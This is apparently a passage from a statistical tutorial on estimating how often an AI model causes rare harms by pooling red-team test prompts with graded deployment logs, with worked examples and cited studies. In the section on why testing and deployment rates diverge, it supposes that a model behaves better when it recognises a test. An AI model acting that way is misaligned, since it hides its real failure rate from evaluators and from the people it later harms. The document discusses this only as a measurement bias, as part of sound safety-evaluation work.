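θ̂ = (1/N) Σ m̂(Xᵢ) + Σ a(Xⱼ) [Yⱼ − m̂(Xⱼ)],

where the first sum runs over the logs and the second over the graded conversations. The weight is

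a(x) = 1 / ( N [ s(x) + e(x)/(1 − e(x)) ] ),

where s(x) is the share of logs with context x that the developer grades. The square bracket is the number of verdicts in context x for every log in that context, so residuals count for more where verdicts are scarce.

Step 5 corrects errors in the harm model. Suppose the model predicts a 1% harm rate in sensitive contexts, where the true rate is 2%. Step 4 then gives 14.95 per 100,000, which is 10 too low. With all 100,000 logs graded, the 9,000 sensitive residuals average one percentage point. Each has a weight of 0.11 per 100,000, so they add back about 10 per 100,000.

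In step 6, a log contributes [m̂(X) − θ̂]/N, a graded conversation contributes a(X)[Y − m̂(X)], and a graded log contributes the sum of the two. These contributions estimate the influence function that determines the efficiency bound, so the standard error approaches the bound in large samples if both models are accurate.

The residuals are informative only if the harm model was fitted without the verdicts used to compute them. A flexible model could memorise all 160 failures in the evaluation. Its residuals on those prompts would then be zero, and step 5 would correct nothing, however wrong the model's predictions for the logs were. Cross-fitting prevents this. The developer splits the data into, for example, five parts, fits both models on four of them, applies the fitted models to the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. In *Towards the Efficient Inference by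 Incorporating Automated Computational Phenotypes under Covariate Shift*, Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025) split the labeled and unlabeled data separately, so that every part has the same mix of both. When a harm is rare, spreading the failures evenly across the parts and repeating the calculation with several random splits also helps, because the estimate can depend noticeably on which parts a few failures fall into.

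### Ungraded, partly graded and fully graded logs

The same formula covers all three situations, with s(x) equal to 0 when the developer has graded no logs and 1 when it has graded them all. The next table shows how far, in harms per 100,000, one unexpected failure moves the estimate in the two-context example.

| Logs graded | Weight a(x) | One ordinary failure | One sensitive failure |
|---|---|---|---|
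| None | w(x)/n_E | 49.5 | 0.13 |
| A random 10,000 of 100,000 | 1/(N[0.1 + e/(1 − e)]) | 8.3 | 0.12 |
| All 100,000 | (1 − e(x))/N | 0.98 | 0.11 |

Ying and colleagues give the estimator for the first row and Qiu and colleagues the one for the last.

The graded logs need not be a random sample. The developer can grade half of the sensitive logs and a twentieth of the others, as long as s(x) reflects those shares. But no choice of s(x) can correct for selection that depends on something outside the recorded features, such as a user's complaint. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) study a related case where past decisions based on recorded features determine which outcomes are observed, and the target population also has a different mix of features. On hospital records, their estimate of a prediction model's error in the target population was closer to the truth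 than estimates that corrected for only one of these two problems.

### Which features?

If a developer records too few features, the harm rate within a context can differ between evaluation and deployment because testers and users send different mixes of requests. Suppose users make 90% of their sensitive requests outright, and the model fails on 1% of these. They write the other 10% as fictional stories, and the model fails on 11%. The overall rate in sensitive conversations is still 2%. If testers write half of their sensitive prompts as stories, the model will fail on 6% of their sensitive prompts. A developer who records only whether a conversation is sensitive would then pool 1,000 logs at 2% with 8,000 prompts at 6%, and would estimate θ at 60.5 per 100,000 instead of 24.95. Also recording whether the request is a story removes the bias, and the standard error is about 2.8.

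D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* that adding features makes it more plausible that similar cases have similar outcomes, but also makes it easier to predict which group a case belongs to. Many estimators assume strict overlap, which requires e(x) to stay between some η and 1 − η for every context. Under this assumption, no classifier can tell the two groups apart with accuracy above 1 − η. As the number of features grows, the average difference between the groups per feature must therefore shrink towards zero, unless the features are strongly correlated. Even a single feature violates strict overlap if it follows a normal distribution in both groups, unless the two distributions are identical.

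The accuracy of the source classifier is therefore a useful warning, provided the developer measures it on equal numbers of prompts and logs. With 100,000 logs and 10,000 prompts, always guessing "log" would be right 91% of the time. High accuracy doesn't rule out pooling. In the two-context example, guessing that every sensitive conversation is a test would be right about 90% of the time, and pooling works very well. The developer should worry when a classifier is nearly perfect because of features unrelated to harm, such as test prompts that contain no typing errors or share a standard opening line. If such features don't affect how the model behaves, the developer should leave them out of the classifier.

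A full transcript nearly always shows whether it came from an evaluation or from deployment. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, faced the same problem when estimating the effect of a text's tone, such as whether a polite email gets a faster reply. The text determines the tone, so adjusting for the whole text leaves no overlap. They train a language model to predict the outcome from the text under each tone, then use only those two predictions as features in the rest of the estimation.

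If harm rates match between testing and use given the full text, the only feature the developer needs in principle is the chance of harm given that text. Among all conversations with a 2% chance of harm, 2% end in harm in both sources, however else tests differ from users' requests. But the developer has to learn this chance from the failures, and a predictor trained on a few dozen failures will miss some of what matters. Gui and Veitch guard against this by also training their network to predict the tone, which makes it less likely to discard text related to both tone and outcome. A developer could instead compute the risk score from the graded traffic of an earlier model, which contains many more failures, and add a few features on which the new model is likely to behave differently.

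### From a classifier to weights

The classifier's output converts directly into the density ratio:

w(x) = (n_E/N) × (1 − e(x))/e(x).

In the example, ordinary contexts contain 99,000 logs and 2,000 prompts, so e is about 0.02, and the formula gives 0.1 × 49.5 = 4.95, as before. The classifier has to produce accurate probabilities, which is harder than identifying the right source. If it estimated e as 0.01 instead of 0.02 for ordinary contexts, it would still classify every conversation the same way, but the density ratio would double.

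An error in e(x) matters much less after release. With fully graded logs, the weight is (1 − e(x))/N, so changing e(x) from 0.02 to 0.01 raises it by about 1%. No weight can exceed 1/N, so one surprising failure can move the estimate by at most 1 per 100,000.

Before release, dividing by a small estimated probability makes the weights unstable. An alternative is to fit the density ratio directly, by choosing the function β that minimises

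(average of β(X)² over evaluation prompts) − 2 × (average of β(X) over logs).

An average over the logs equals an average over the prompts weighted by w, so this expression is the mean squared difference between β and w over the prompts, minus a constant. The developer can therefore fit w by least squares without observing it. Statisticians call this criterion a Riesz loss.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared directly fitted weights with weights built from separate classifiers, using ratings of chatbot conversations. One dataset contains 300 conversations, each with 25 human ratings of harmfulness on a four-point scale. The graded conversations mostly involved a single type of harm, whereas the target conversations involved several. The researchers summarized the text of each conversation as 15 numbers, and results were stable with 12 or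 more. Averaged over their experiments on this dataset, 95% confidence intervals contained the true average rating 86% of the time with directly fitted weights and 32% of the time with classifier-based weights. Intervals from the plain average of the human ratings never contained it. On a second dataset, of helpfulness ratings, the figures were 93% with directly fitted weights and 82% with classifier-based weights. These are averages of ordinary ratings, so estimates of a rare harm would probably be less reliable.

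Large weights can make the estimate imprecise even when they are correct. *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) assumes that the average squared density ratio is finite, to rule out "explosive" weights. Many analysts cap, or clip, the weights at a chosen maximum. Suppose 99% of the prompts are sensitive and the developer has graded no logs, so ordinary prompts have a density ratio of 99. Clipping that ratio at 20 lowers the standard error of the reweighted estimate from 70 to about 14 per 100,000. It also lowers the average estimate from 24.95 to 21 per 100,000, because it removes four fifths of the harm in ordinary conversations from the calculation.

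Clipping a plain reweighted estimate always biases it downwards, and it removes harm from the contexts the testers neglected. The reduction in variance is probably worth that bias here. In the six-step procedure, clipping shrinks only the correction in step 5. This causes no bias if the harm model is right about ordinary contexts, but if the model predicts no harm there, as it often will, the bias is the same as for plain reweighting.

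Weights can also look well behaved when the logs contain little relevant data. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to estimate the quality of one language model by reweighting another's responses to 4,961 prompts. Smoothing the weights raised the Kish effective sample size from below 1% of the sample to above 80%, but the reweighted estimates ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, which is about chance. The logged responses rarely resembled what the target model would write, and smoothing the weights did not add any that did.

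### When both models are somewhat wrong

If the weights used are â(x) and the correct ones are a(x), the bias of the pooled estimate is

E_D[ (m̂(X) − m(X)) × (1 − â(X)/a(X)) ].

This expression comes from adding the error in step 4 to the average correction in step 5. It is zero if either the harm model or the weights are right, even if the other is wrong, a property statisticians call double robustness. When both are slightly wrong, the errors multiply. If the harm model is 20% too high in ordinary contexts and the weights there are 20% too low, using either alone would misstate ordinary harm by 20%, while the combined estimate is off by 4%.

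The confidence interval is valid only if this bias is small compared with the standard error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Guerdan and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues therefore require the product of the two models' errors to shrink faster than 1/√n. It is enough for each error to shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/4), a rate that halves the error whenever the data grow sixteenfold. Many machine-learning methods can do this in theory.

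The theorems are stated in terms of the number of conversations, but a harm model's accuracy depends mainly on the number of harms. A sample of 100,000 conversations may contain only 36 harms. If they are spread evenly over six contexts, each context has six, and each observed rate has a standard error of about 41% of its value. A flexible model with 20 features could easily be off by half. With 36 harms, the standard error of the estimate of θ is about 17% of θ. If the model is off by half and the developer wants the bias to stay below a quarter of that standard error, the weights must be right to within about 8% in the contexts where harm occurs. A bias as large as the standard error would cut the coverage of a 95% interval to 83%.

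That accuracy is hard to reach before release, because the harm model is worst in the neglected contexts, where the weights are both largest and least certain. The problem is much smaller once the developer has graded the logs. In ordinary contexts, the harm model is fitted to only about five failures, but the weights barely depend on the classifier. In sensitive contexts, where most verdicts come from the evaluation, the weights depend on it more. If the classifier estimated e as 0.85 instead of 0.89, they would be 35% too high. But the harm model is fitted to about 180 sensitive failures and should be within about 8% of the truth, so the bias is about 0.5 per 100,000, well below the standard error of 2.7.

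Qiu and colleagues prove that under covariate shift, in the usual ways of describing the data, any regular estimator whose influence function stays valid however badly both models fit must be equivalent to the share of harms among the graded logs. So a developer who wants the gain from pooling has to rely on at least one of the models.

The correction can also make results worse. In Landesberg and Narayan's study, a doubly robust estimate ranked pairs of systems correctly 94.1% of the time, compared with 94.4% for an estimate based on predictions alone, although they had expected the doubly robust estimate to do better. There was so little overlap that the weighted residuals added mostly noise.

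### Fitted models or a few contexts?

Stratification, the hand calculation at the start of this section, is a special case of the six steps. If m̂(x) is the observed harm rate in each context, the residuals in each context sum to zero, so step 5 changes nothing. The weights come from counting logs and prompts, so no classifier is needed.

The method works well when harms are rare because it doesn't need a precise rate in every context, since independent errors in different contexts partly cancel. Readers can also see which failures the estimate depends on. The method is weak when harm rates and the testers' choices both vary within a context, as in the example with fictional stories. It also fails if a context has logs but no verdicts, which happens more often as contexts get narrower.

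When the data contain a few dozen harms, five to ten contexts probably work better than two flexible models. The developer can form the contexts by cutting a risk score into bands and splitting the riskiest bands by whatever the testers deliberately varied. Fitted models become a better option with several hundred harms. If their estimate differs greatly from the stratified one, the contexts are probably too broad or the weights are wrong.

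### Correcting an automated grader

So far, every verdict has been correct. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines cheap automated predictions with a smaller set of trusted labels. Suppose an automated grader checks all 100,000 logs and experts check a random 10,000. The original method takes the share of logs that the grader flags and adds the average difference between the expert and automated verdicts on the 10,000. A later version, PPI++, controls how much the predictions count:

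θ̂ = (expert harm rate) + λ × (flag rate in all logs − flag rate in the expert sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. Both versions are unbiased even if the grader is poor, but precision depends heavily on λ. The grader from earlier catches 90% of harms and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. The experts' 10,000 verdicts alone give a standard error of 15.8 per 100,000. The original method raises it to 30.8, because most flags are false alarms and their number varies by chance. The best λ is 0.18, which is also the share of flagged conversations that are really harmful, and it lowers the standard error only to 14.6. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.001% of harmless conversations instead, the best λ would lower the standard error to 7.5.

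The developer can lower the standard error to 6.9, even with the poorer grader, by having the experts grade all of the roughly 122 flagged conversations and use the rest of their 10,000 verdicts on a random sample of the others. This is the partly graded estimator, with s equal to 1 for flagged logs and about 0.1 for the rest. However, the random sample has only about a one in five chance of including any harm the grader missed, so it provides little information about how many such harms there are.

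Treating the grader's verdicts as true is much worse than any of these options. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, nominal 95% intervals based on an automated judge's raw scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs. Calibrating the scores against trusted labels, and accounting for the uncertainty in the calibration, raised coverage to about 95%. When only 5% of the responses had trusted labels, calibration uncertainty made up about 90% of the variance.

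Ying and colleagues show that the predictions lower the efficiency bound only if they add information beyond the context X, and that the gain comes entirely from predictions on unlabeled data. A grader that reads the model's response adds information, because the response isn't part of X. A risk score computed from the user's request doesn't, although it may help fit the harm model. To get this gain before release, the developer therefore needs the new model's responses to logged conversations.

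PPI++ can also miss useful information when a predictor is good in some contexts and bad in others. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) construct a case in which predictions rise with the outcome in one half of the data and fall with it in the other. The overall correlation is zero, so the best λ is zero and PPI++ doesn't use the predictions at all. Using them in just one half would lower the variance. Xu and Sun's method finds such regions automatically, but it assumes that labeled and unlabeled data have the same mix of features.

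#### Prediction-powered inference under covariate shift

The original method could handle covariate shift only if the analyst knew the density ratio. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends it to any regular, asymptotically linear estimator. This includes estimators of a classifier's true and false positive rates, so a developer could use the method to measure an automated grader's error rates. The extension also allows the labeled and unlabeled data to have different covariate mixes, and the analyst can choose which population to estimate. For θ before release, the target is the population of ungraded logs.

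The estimate starts with the average of the evaluation verdicts, each weighted by (1 − e(x))/e(x). It then adds a multiple of the difference between the average prediction for deployment and the average prediction for the evaluation prompts, weighted the same way as the verdicts. With the best multiple, which the analyst can estimate from the data, the large-sample variance is never higher than that of the weighted verdicts alone. An earlier proposal for data with different mixes lacked this multiple and could do worse than using no predictions.

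This estimator generally doesn't reach the efficiency bound. It would reach it for a harm rate if the prediction equalled m(x) in every context, but Zou and colleagues call that unrealistic. Scaling every prediction by the same number can't correct a predictor that is too high in some contexts and too low in others, whereas the six-step procedure fits m(x) afresh. The advantage of this estimator is that the analyst can use any existing predictor unchanged.

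For rare harms, the shortfall is small. In the two-context example before release, reweighting with a known density ratio and no predictions comes within 1% of the bound, because nearly all the variance comes from chance in the verdicts, which no prediction from the context can remove. The weights are a larger problem. The main theorem for the unlabeled population treats e(x) as known, as it would be in a planned survey. Zou and colleagues also allow estimated probabilities, but these have to be about as accurate as those from a correctly specified formula with a few unknown coefficients. A flexible classifier trained on text will rarely be that accurate.

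### Intervals when failures are few

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the two-context example, before release, this interval would contain the true rate only about a quarter of the time. Usually no ordinary prompt fails, so the estimated harm rate and variance for ordinary conversations are both zero. The interval is then about 17 to 23 per 100,000, which misses the true rate of 24.95. The bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on random resamples of the data, has the same flaw because resampling 2,000 harmless verdicts never produces a harmful one.

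A safer method uses exact limits for the counts. With no failures in 2,000 ordinary prompts, the 97.5% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.18%. With 160 failures in 8,000 sensitive prompts, it is 2.3%. Weighting these limits by deployment shares gives an upper limit for θ of about 206 per 100,000. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the combined limit is valid at least 95% of the time, apart from the small uncertainty about the deployment mix. The combined limit is more than eight times the true rate, but the evaluation data alone do not support a much lower limit.

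After release, using exact limits mainly raises the upper end of the interval. Five ordinary failures are compatible with an expected number from 1.6 to 11.7, which extends much further above five than below it. To combine the contexts, the developer can square the distance from the estimate to the exact limit in each one, add the squares, and take the square root, doing this separately for the lower and upper limits. This gives an interval of about 20 to 32 per 100,000, compared with 20 to 30 from the usual formula.

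### Prompts that fail together

All these intervals assume that verdicts are independent. Testers often write a template, such as a request for help with a scam that leaves the target and the method blank, and fill it in many times. If the model falls for one version, it will probably fall for others. The intra-template correlation ρ measures this. With M prompts per template, the variance of the failure rate is

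1 + (M − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent prompts. With 50 prompts per template and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 8,000 sensitive prompts would then come from 160 templates and be worth about 2,320 independent prompts.

When failures are rare, even a correlation of 0.05 means there are large differences between templates. With an average failure rate of 2%, it could mean that 29% of the templates fail 6.9% of the time and the others never fail.

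If the sensitive prompts are clustered in this way, the standard error from pooling all verdicts equally rises from 2.7 to 3.5 per 100,000. Equal pooling is also no longer the best choice, because each test verdict now carries less information than a log verdict. Reducing the evaluation's share of the weight in sensitive contexts from 89% to 70% lowers the standard error to 3.3.

To allow for clustering in step 6, the developer sums the contributions of each template's prompts before squaring. This works without knowing ρ, but it requires reasonably many templates and is unreliable if nearly all the failures come from three or four of them. In cross-fitting, all prompts from a template should go into the same part of the data. Otherwise the harm model is tested on near-copies of prompts it was trained on, and its residuals will be too small.

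Several answers to the same prompt also form a cluster, as do rewrites of one request. The logs contain clusters too, because one user may hold many similar conversations and thousands of users may copy the same popular prompt. If the clusters differ in size, M should be the cluster size averaged over conversations, which can be far larger than the average over clusters. Suppose 99,000 logs come from users with one conversation each and 1,000 come from a single user. The average user has about one conversation, but M is about 11, and with ρ = 0.05 the variance rises by about half.

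## What if similar conversations have different harm rates in testing and in use?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed covariate shift, which means that within each recorded context, the model causes harm equally often in testing and in use. When that assumption fails, the pooled estimate is biased, and a larger evaluation doesn't remove the bias. In the two-context example, the harm rate in sensitive conversations is 2% in use. If the rate on sensitive test prompts differs from that by about half a percentage point or more, pooling is no better than using the logs alone. A statistical test usually fails to detect a half-point difference, so the developer needs a reason from outside the data to believe the difference is small.

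### How the rates come apart

Testers who try to break a model behave differently from ordinary users. A tester may rephrase a refused request ten times, while most users give up after the first refusal, so the model fails more often in testing. The model can also fail more often in use, because a determined attacker may spend weeks on a trick that no tester thought of and then share it.

Features that the developer didn't record have the same effect, as in the earlier example of requests written as fictional stories. Wu, Luo and Geng (2023), in *On the Comparative Analysis of Average Treatment Effects Estimation via Data Combination*, note that analysts often can't record enough features to remove every difference.

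The model's set-up may also differ. In deployment it may have web search, memory of earlier conversations, or a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's first message). Any of these can change its answer to the same request.

Finally, a model may behave better when it recognises a test. If it recognised half of the sensitive test prompts and never failed on those, its failure rate in testing would be 1% instead of 2%. This lowers the pooled estimate, whereas persistent testers raise it, so a developer who knows that both are happening may still not know whether the estimate is too high or too low.

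### When graders make mistakes

Harm rates can also differ because of grading, for example when experts grade the evaluation prompts and an automated grader checks the logs. Suppose the automated grader detects 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 5,000. In 100,000 logs, it detects about 22.5 of the 24.95 harms and adds 20 false alarms, so the apparent rate is 42.5 per 100,000, which is 70% too high. On sensitive test prompts, where harm is more common, the same grader would give a rate of 1.82% instead of 2%, which is 9% too low.

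*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with this problem when it estimates each day how often users see prohibited content. False alarms matter most when violations are rare, so the company tunes its grader to produce few of them while still meeting a minimum detection rate. It treats a sudden rise in the estimate as suspect until the grader has rechecked the sample and experts have reviewed the most influential positives.

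If one grader checks both sources and has the same error rates in each, the graded harm rates still match within every context. Pooling then gives a precise estimate of the graded harm rate rather than the true one, and comparing the two sources won't reveal the grader's errors.

The correction described earlier, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper, requires the grader's error rates on the conversations being graded. If the developer measured a false-alarm rate of 0.03% on test prompts but the rate on the logs was 0.02%, the corrected estimate would be 13.8 per 100,000, little more than half the true rate.

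Dobi and colleagues warn that error rates may depend on how risky the content is, so they measure them on a subsample drawn the same way as the main sample. For a rare harm, this takes a lot of expert time. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.02% with a standard error of 0.005 percentage points would take about 80,000 harmless conversations. Having experts review every flagged log, as described earlier, takes much less time.

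A larger calibration sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about an audit of 288 graded items and a separate target set of 300. More audited items would narrow the interval, but the correction would still depend on the grader making the same errors on both sets.

Weak graders amplify such mismatches. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a grader's quality by J, its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, and shows that errors from reusing a calibration made on other data grow in proportion to 1/J. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Applying a single calibration to both models on these questions produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler compared models, but a calibration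 carried over from test prompts to deployment logs has the same weakness.

Missed harms are a separate problem, and *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a severe case from agents that handle customer transactions. An automated grader caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. With a grader that poor, a flagged rate of 10% could mean a true rate from 29% to 56%, depending on the grader's error rates. Without human grading, a flagged rate of zero would put no limit on the true rate.

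### The bias of the pooled estimate

From here on, assume again that every verdict is correct. Let m_E(x) be the harm rate in context x in testing, while m(x) remains the rate in deployment. The pooled estimator gives the evaluation a share π(x) of the weight in context x, so on average it estimates the harm rate there as

(1 − π(x)) m(x) + π(x) m_E(x) = m(x) + π(x) [m_E(x) − m(x)].

Averaging over deployment conversations gives the bias:

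bias = E_D[ π(X) (m_E(X) − m(X)) ].

A mismatch therefore matters most in contexts where most of the verdicts come from the evaluation, which are also where pooling was supposed to help. Qiu and colleagues derive a more general formula that reduces to the one above.

Suppose sensitive prompts fail 3% of the time in testing and 2% of the time in use. Sensitive conversations are 1% of deployment and π is 8/9, so the bias is 0.01 × 8/9 × 0.01, or 8.9 per 100,000. The total error, meaning the square root of squared bias plus variance, is √(8.9² + 2.7²), or about 9.3, ignoring a slight rise in variance from the extra test failures. The estimate from the logs alone has a total error of 5.0, so pooling nearly doubles it.

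Pooling helps only while its squared bias is smaller than the reduction in variance. That reduction is 24.94 − 7.42 = 17.52, so the bias must stay below √17.52, or about 4.2 per 100,000. The bias reaches that size when the testing and use rates in sensitive contexts differ by 0.47 percentage points, so pooling stops helping when the testing rate rises above about 2.47% or falls below about 1.53%.

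When only one context has a mismatch, the break-even difference is approximately

√( v(x) (1/L + 1/T) ),

where L and T are the numbers of log and test verdicts in that context. This is also the standard error of the difference between the two observed harm rates. In other words, pooling helps only if the true difference is smaller than the error with which the data can measure it.

With ten times as many evaluation prompts, the break-even difference would be about 0.45 points instead of 0.47, because it depends mostly on the 1,000 sensitive logs. With ten times as many graded logs, it would fall to 0.21 points. As graded logs accumulate, the developer gains less from the evaluation, and the harm rates in testing and in use must be closer for it to help at all.

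Before release, every verdict comes from the evaluation, so the same mismatch produces a slightly larger bias of 10 per 100,000. Because the standard error is already 15.7, the total error rises only to 18.7. Mismatch accounts for a smaller share of the error at this stage, but the developer has no graded logs with which to detect it.

### Testing for a mismatch

Once the developer has graded logs, it can compare the pooled and deployment-only estimates. Qiu and colleagues propose the statistic

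z = (pooled estimate − deployment-only estimate) / √(SE_L² − SE_P²),

where SE_L is the standard error from the logs alone and SE_P is the pooled standard error. Under covariate shift, the error of an efficient pooled estimate is uncorrelated with the gap between the two estimates. The variance of the gap is therefore the difference between the two variances, and z follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. A 5% test rejects covariate shift when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

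In the example, the denominator is √17.52, or 4.2 per 100,000, which is exactly the break-even bias. So at break-even the expected value of z is 1, and the test rejects only about 17% of the time. More data won't change this, because the break-even bias shrinks in proportion to the denominator. If the testing rate is 3%, the expected z is 2.1 and the test rejects 56% of the time, so it misses the mismatch 44% of the time even though the mismatch nearly doubles the error. The testing rate would have to be about 3.3% for the test to have an 80% chance of rejecting, and at that rate the total error of pooling would be 12 per 100,000.

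Passing the test does not make the pooled estimate more accurate. In large samples the pooled estimate is statistically independent of z, so its bias is the same whether or not the data pass. At break-even, the usual 95% interval around it contains the true rate about 66% of the time, even among developers whose data passed. With a testing rate of 3%, it does so about 10% of the time.

The test can also pass because errors cancel. Suppose testers' prompts about scams fail one percentage point more often than users' requests, prompts about weapons fail one point less often, and the two topics have equal numbers of logs and of prompts. The pooled estimate of θ is then unbiased, although the pooled rate for each topic is wrong. Qiu and colleagues therefore treat the test as a check on whether the pooled estimate converges to θ, not on whether covariate shift holds. If users later make more requests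 about weapons and fewer about scams, the errors will no longer cancel.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they add outside patients to the control group of a trial. Some use a "test-then-pool" rule, which includes the outside patients unless a test finds a significant difference. *A Non-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Bounding Bias in Hybrid Control Trials* (2025) reports the criticism that such tests don't reliably detect bias. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) adds that the error rates of the whole procedure may differ from those of always pooling or never pooling, so an analyst can't rely on the standard formulas for either.

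### Stating how large the mismatch could be

A sensitivity analysis recomputes the estimate under a range of assumed mismatches. Wu and colleagues suggest assuming that the deployment rate is ε times the testing rate in every context, and reporting an estimate and an interval for each plausible value of ε. Other analysts vary the difference between the rates instead of the ratio. A ratio seems more natural for rare harms, because a difference of one percentage point that is possible in sensitive contexts would be far too large in ordinary ones.

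Suppose that before release the developer observes a 3% failure rate on sensitive prompts and already knows the failure rate in ordinary contexts from other evidence. If ε for sensitive contexts lies between 0.5 and 1.5, θ lies between 20 and 50 per 100,000, before allowing for sampling error. The developer can also calculate which ε would change its decision. If its limit for release is 40 per 100,000, the model passes unless real sensitive conversations fail at least 17% more often than the test prompts. Colleagues who don't know the statistics can still discuss whether that is likely.

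The drawback is that the range for ε has to come from judgement, and an honest range may be too wide to support a conclusion. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* gives three estimated differences between the arms of an experiment: 2.3, 7.0 and −16.7 percentage points. When the analysis allowed the rate in each arm to be wrong by up to five points, only the −16.7-point difference was certain to keep its sign.

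### Correcting for a known mismatch

If the developer knew how testing rates translate into deployment rates, it could correct the evaluation before pooling. Wu and colleagues use a posterior drift function, ψ, to convert the testing rate m_E(x) into the deployment rate m(x), so that m(x) = ψ(m_E(x)). Covariate shift is the special case ψ(u) = u, where the two rates are equal.

The correction changes how much a test verdict is worth. A small error in the testing rate becomes an error in the deployment rate after multiplication by the slope of ψ, written ψ′. In context x, one graded log therefore carries as much information as

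r(x) = ψ′(m_E(x))² × v_E(x)/v(x)

test verdicts, where v_E(x) = m_E(x)(1 − m_E(x)) is the outcome variance in testing. This is the effective-sample-size ratio of Wu and colleagues, and under covariate shift it equals 1.

Suppose the developer knows that users' sensitive conversations fail two thirds as often as testers' sensitive prompts, with rates of 2% and 3%. Then r is (4/9) × 0.0291/0.0196, or 0.66, and each sensitive prompt is worth about 1.5 sensitive logs. The pooled standard error falls from 2.7 to 2.6 per 100,000. Persistent testers make the evaluation more informative here because the 8,000 prompts produce 240 failures instead of 160, and the developer knows exactly how much to scale down the failure rate.

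The factor ψ is hard to know. If the developer used 0.8 when the true value was two thirds, the bias would be 3.6 per 100,000, not far below break-even. Estimating the factor from the same logs doesn't help when there is only one sensitive context, because multiplying the testing rate by the observed ratio of the two rates gives back the rate in the logs. It could help if many contexts shared one factor, since the developer would then need the logs only to estimate that factor and could take the relative rates from the evaluation. The developer could also estimate the factor from an earlier model's tests and logs, assuming it is the same for the new model.

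A drift function also makes the estimate depend more on the harm model. Wu and colleagues show that the estimate remains doubly robust when ψ multiplies every rate by the same known constant. For other drift functions, they guarantee consistency only if the harm model is correct.

### Pooling only where the sources match

A developer who doubts some of the test prompts can still use the others. The framework of Graham and colleagues allows a source to match the target population for some values of the features and not for others. For example, the evaluation might match deployment for requests copied from real users but not for elaborate role-play that testers invented. The developer would then pool the evaluation and log data for the copied requests, and estimate the harm rate for role-play from the logs alone.

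This protects against the known mismatch but reduces precision. Suppose the developer trusts the tests in only half of the sensitive contexts, and the two halves have the same traffic, harm rate and number of prompts. The standard error is then 4.0 per 100,000, compared with 2.7 for full pooling and 5.0 for no pooling. The developer should choose the trusted contexts before looking at the failure rates, as Li and Luedtke advise for whole data sources.

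Another assumption, such as label shift, could in principle replace covariate shift. Under label shift, the share of harmful conversations may change, but the mix of contexts among harmful conversations, and among harmless ones, stays the same. This assumption suits diseases and symptoms, since a disease tends to produce the same symptoms however common it is. *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) presents a method for label shift that needs no outcomes from the target population, which would be attractive before release.

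Red-team prompts violate this assumption badly. In the example, about 80% of the harmless test conversations are sensitive, compared with 1% of the harmless conversations in use. Assuming label shift anyway would give a negative harm rate. The assumption is more reasonable when correcting for an automated grader's errors. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which makes this correction, assumes that the grader flags the same share of harmful conversations in testing as in use, and likewise for harmless ones.

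### Letting the data set the weight

Ideally, the developer would pool fully when the sources agree and less as they diverge. A hard test does this crudely by switching from one estimate to the other at z = 1.96. *Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2023) studies smoother rules for combining a precise but possibly biased estimate with a noisier, unbiased one.

One of these is soft thresholding. If z is between −λ and λ, the developer reports the pooled estimate. Otherwise, the developer moves the deployment-only estimate towards the pooled one by λ times the standard error of the gap. In a study of newspapers and voter turnout, the best λ was 0.64, far below the usual cut-off of 1.96. With the same λ, a developer in the two-context example would never move the deployment-only estimate by more than 2.7 per 100,000.

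The next table compares the rules in the example, with errors per 100,000. It uses a normal approximation and holds the variances fixed. The estimate from the logs alone has a total error of 5.0 in every row.

| Sensitive rate in testing | Bias of pooling | Chance that the test rejects | Total error, always pool | Total error, pool if the test passes | Total error, soft thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
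| 2% | 0 | 5% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 2.25% | 2.2 | 8% | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 2.47% | 4.2 | 17% | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| 3% | 8.9 | 56% | 9.3 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| 4% | 17.8 | 99% | 18.0 | 5.2 | 5.7 |

The test protects well against large mismatches but poorly against moderate ones. At a testing rate of 3%, its error is 7.1, well above the error from the logs alone. Soft thresholding keeps much of the gain when the sources match and never does much worse than the logs alone, so it is the better default for a developer who has no view about the mismatch. In the newspaper study, Armstrong and colleagues found that the test-based rule could have a mean squared error 75% higher than the unbiased estimate alone.

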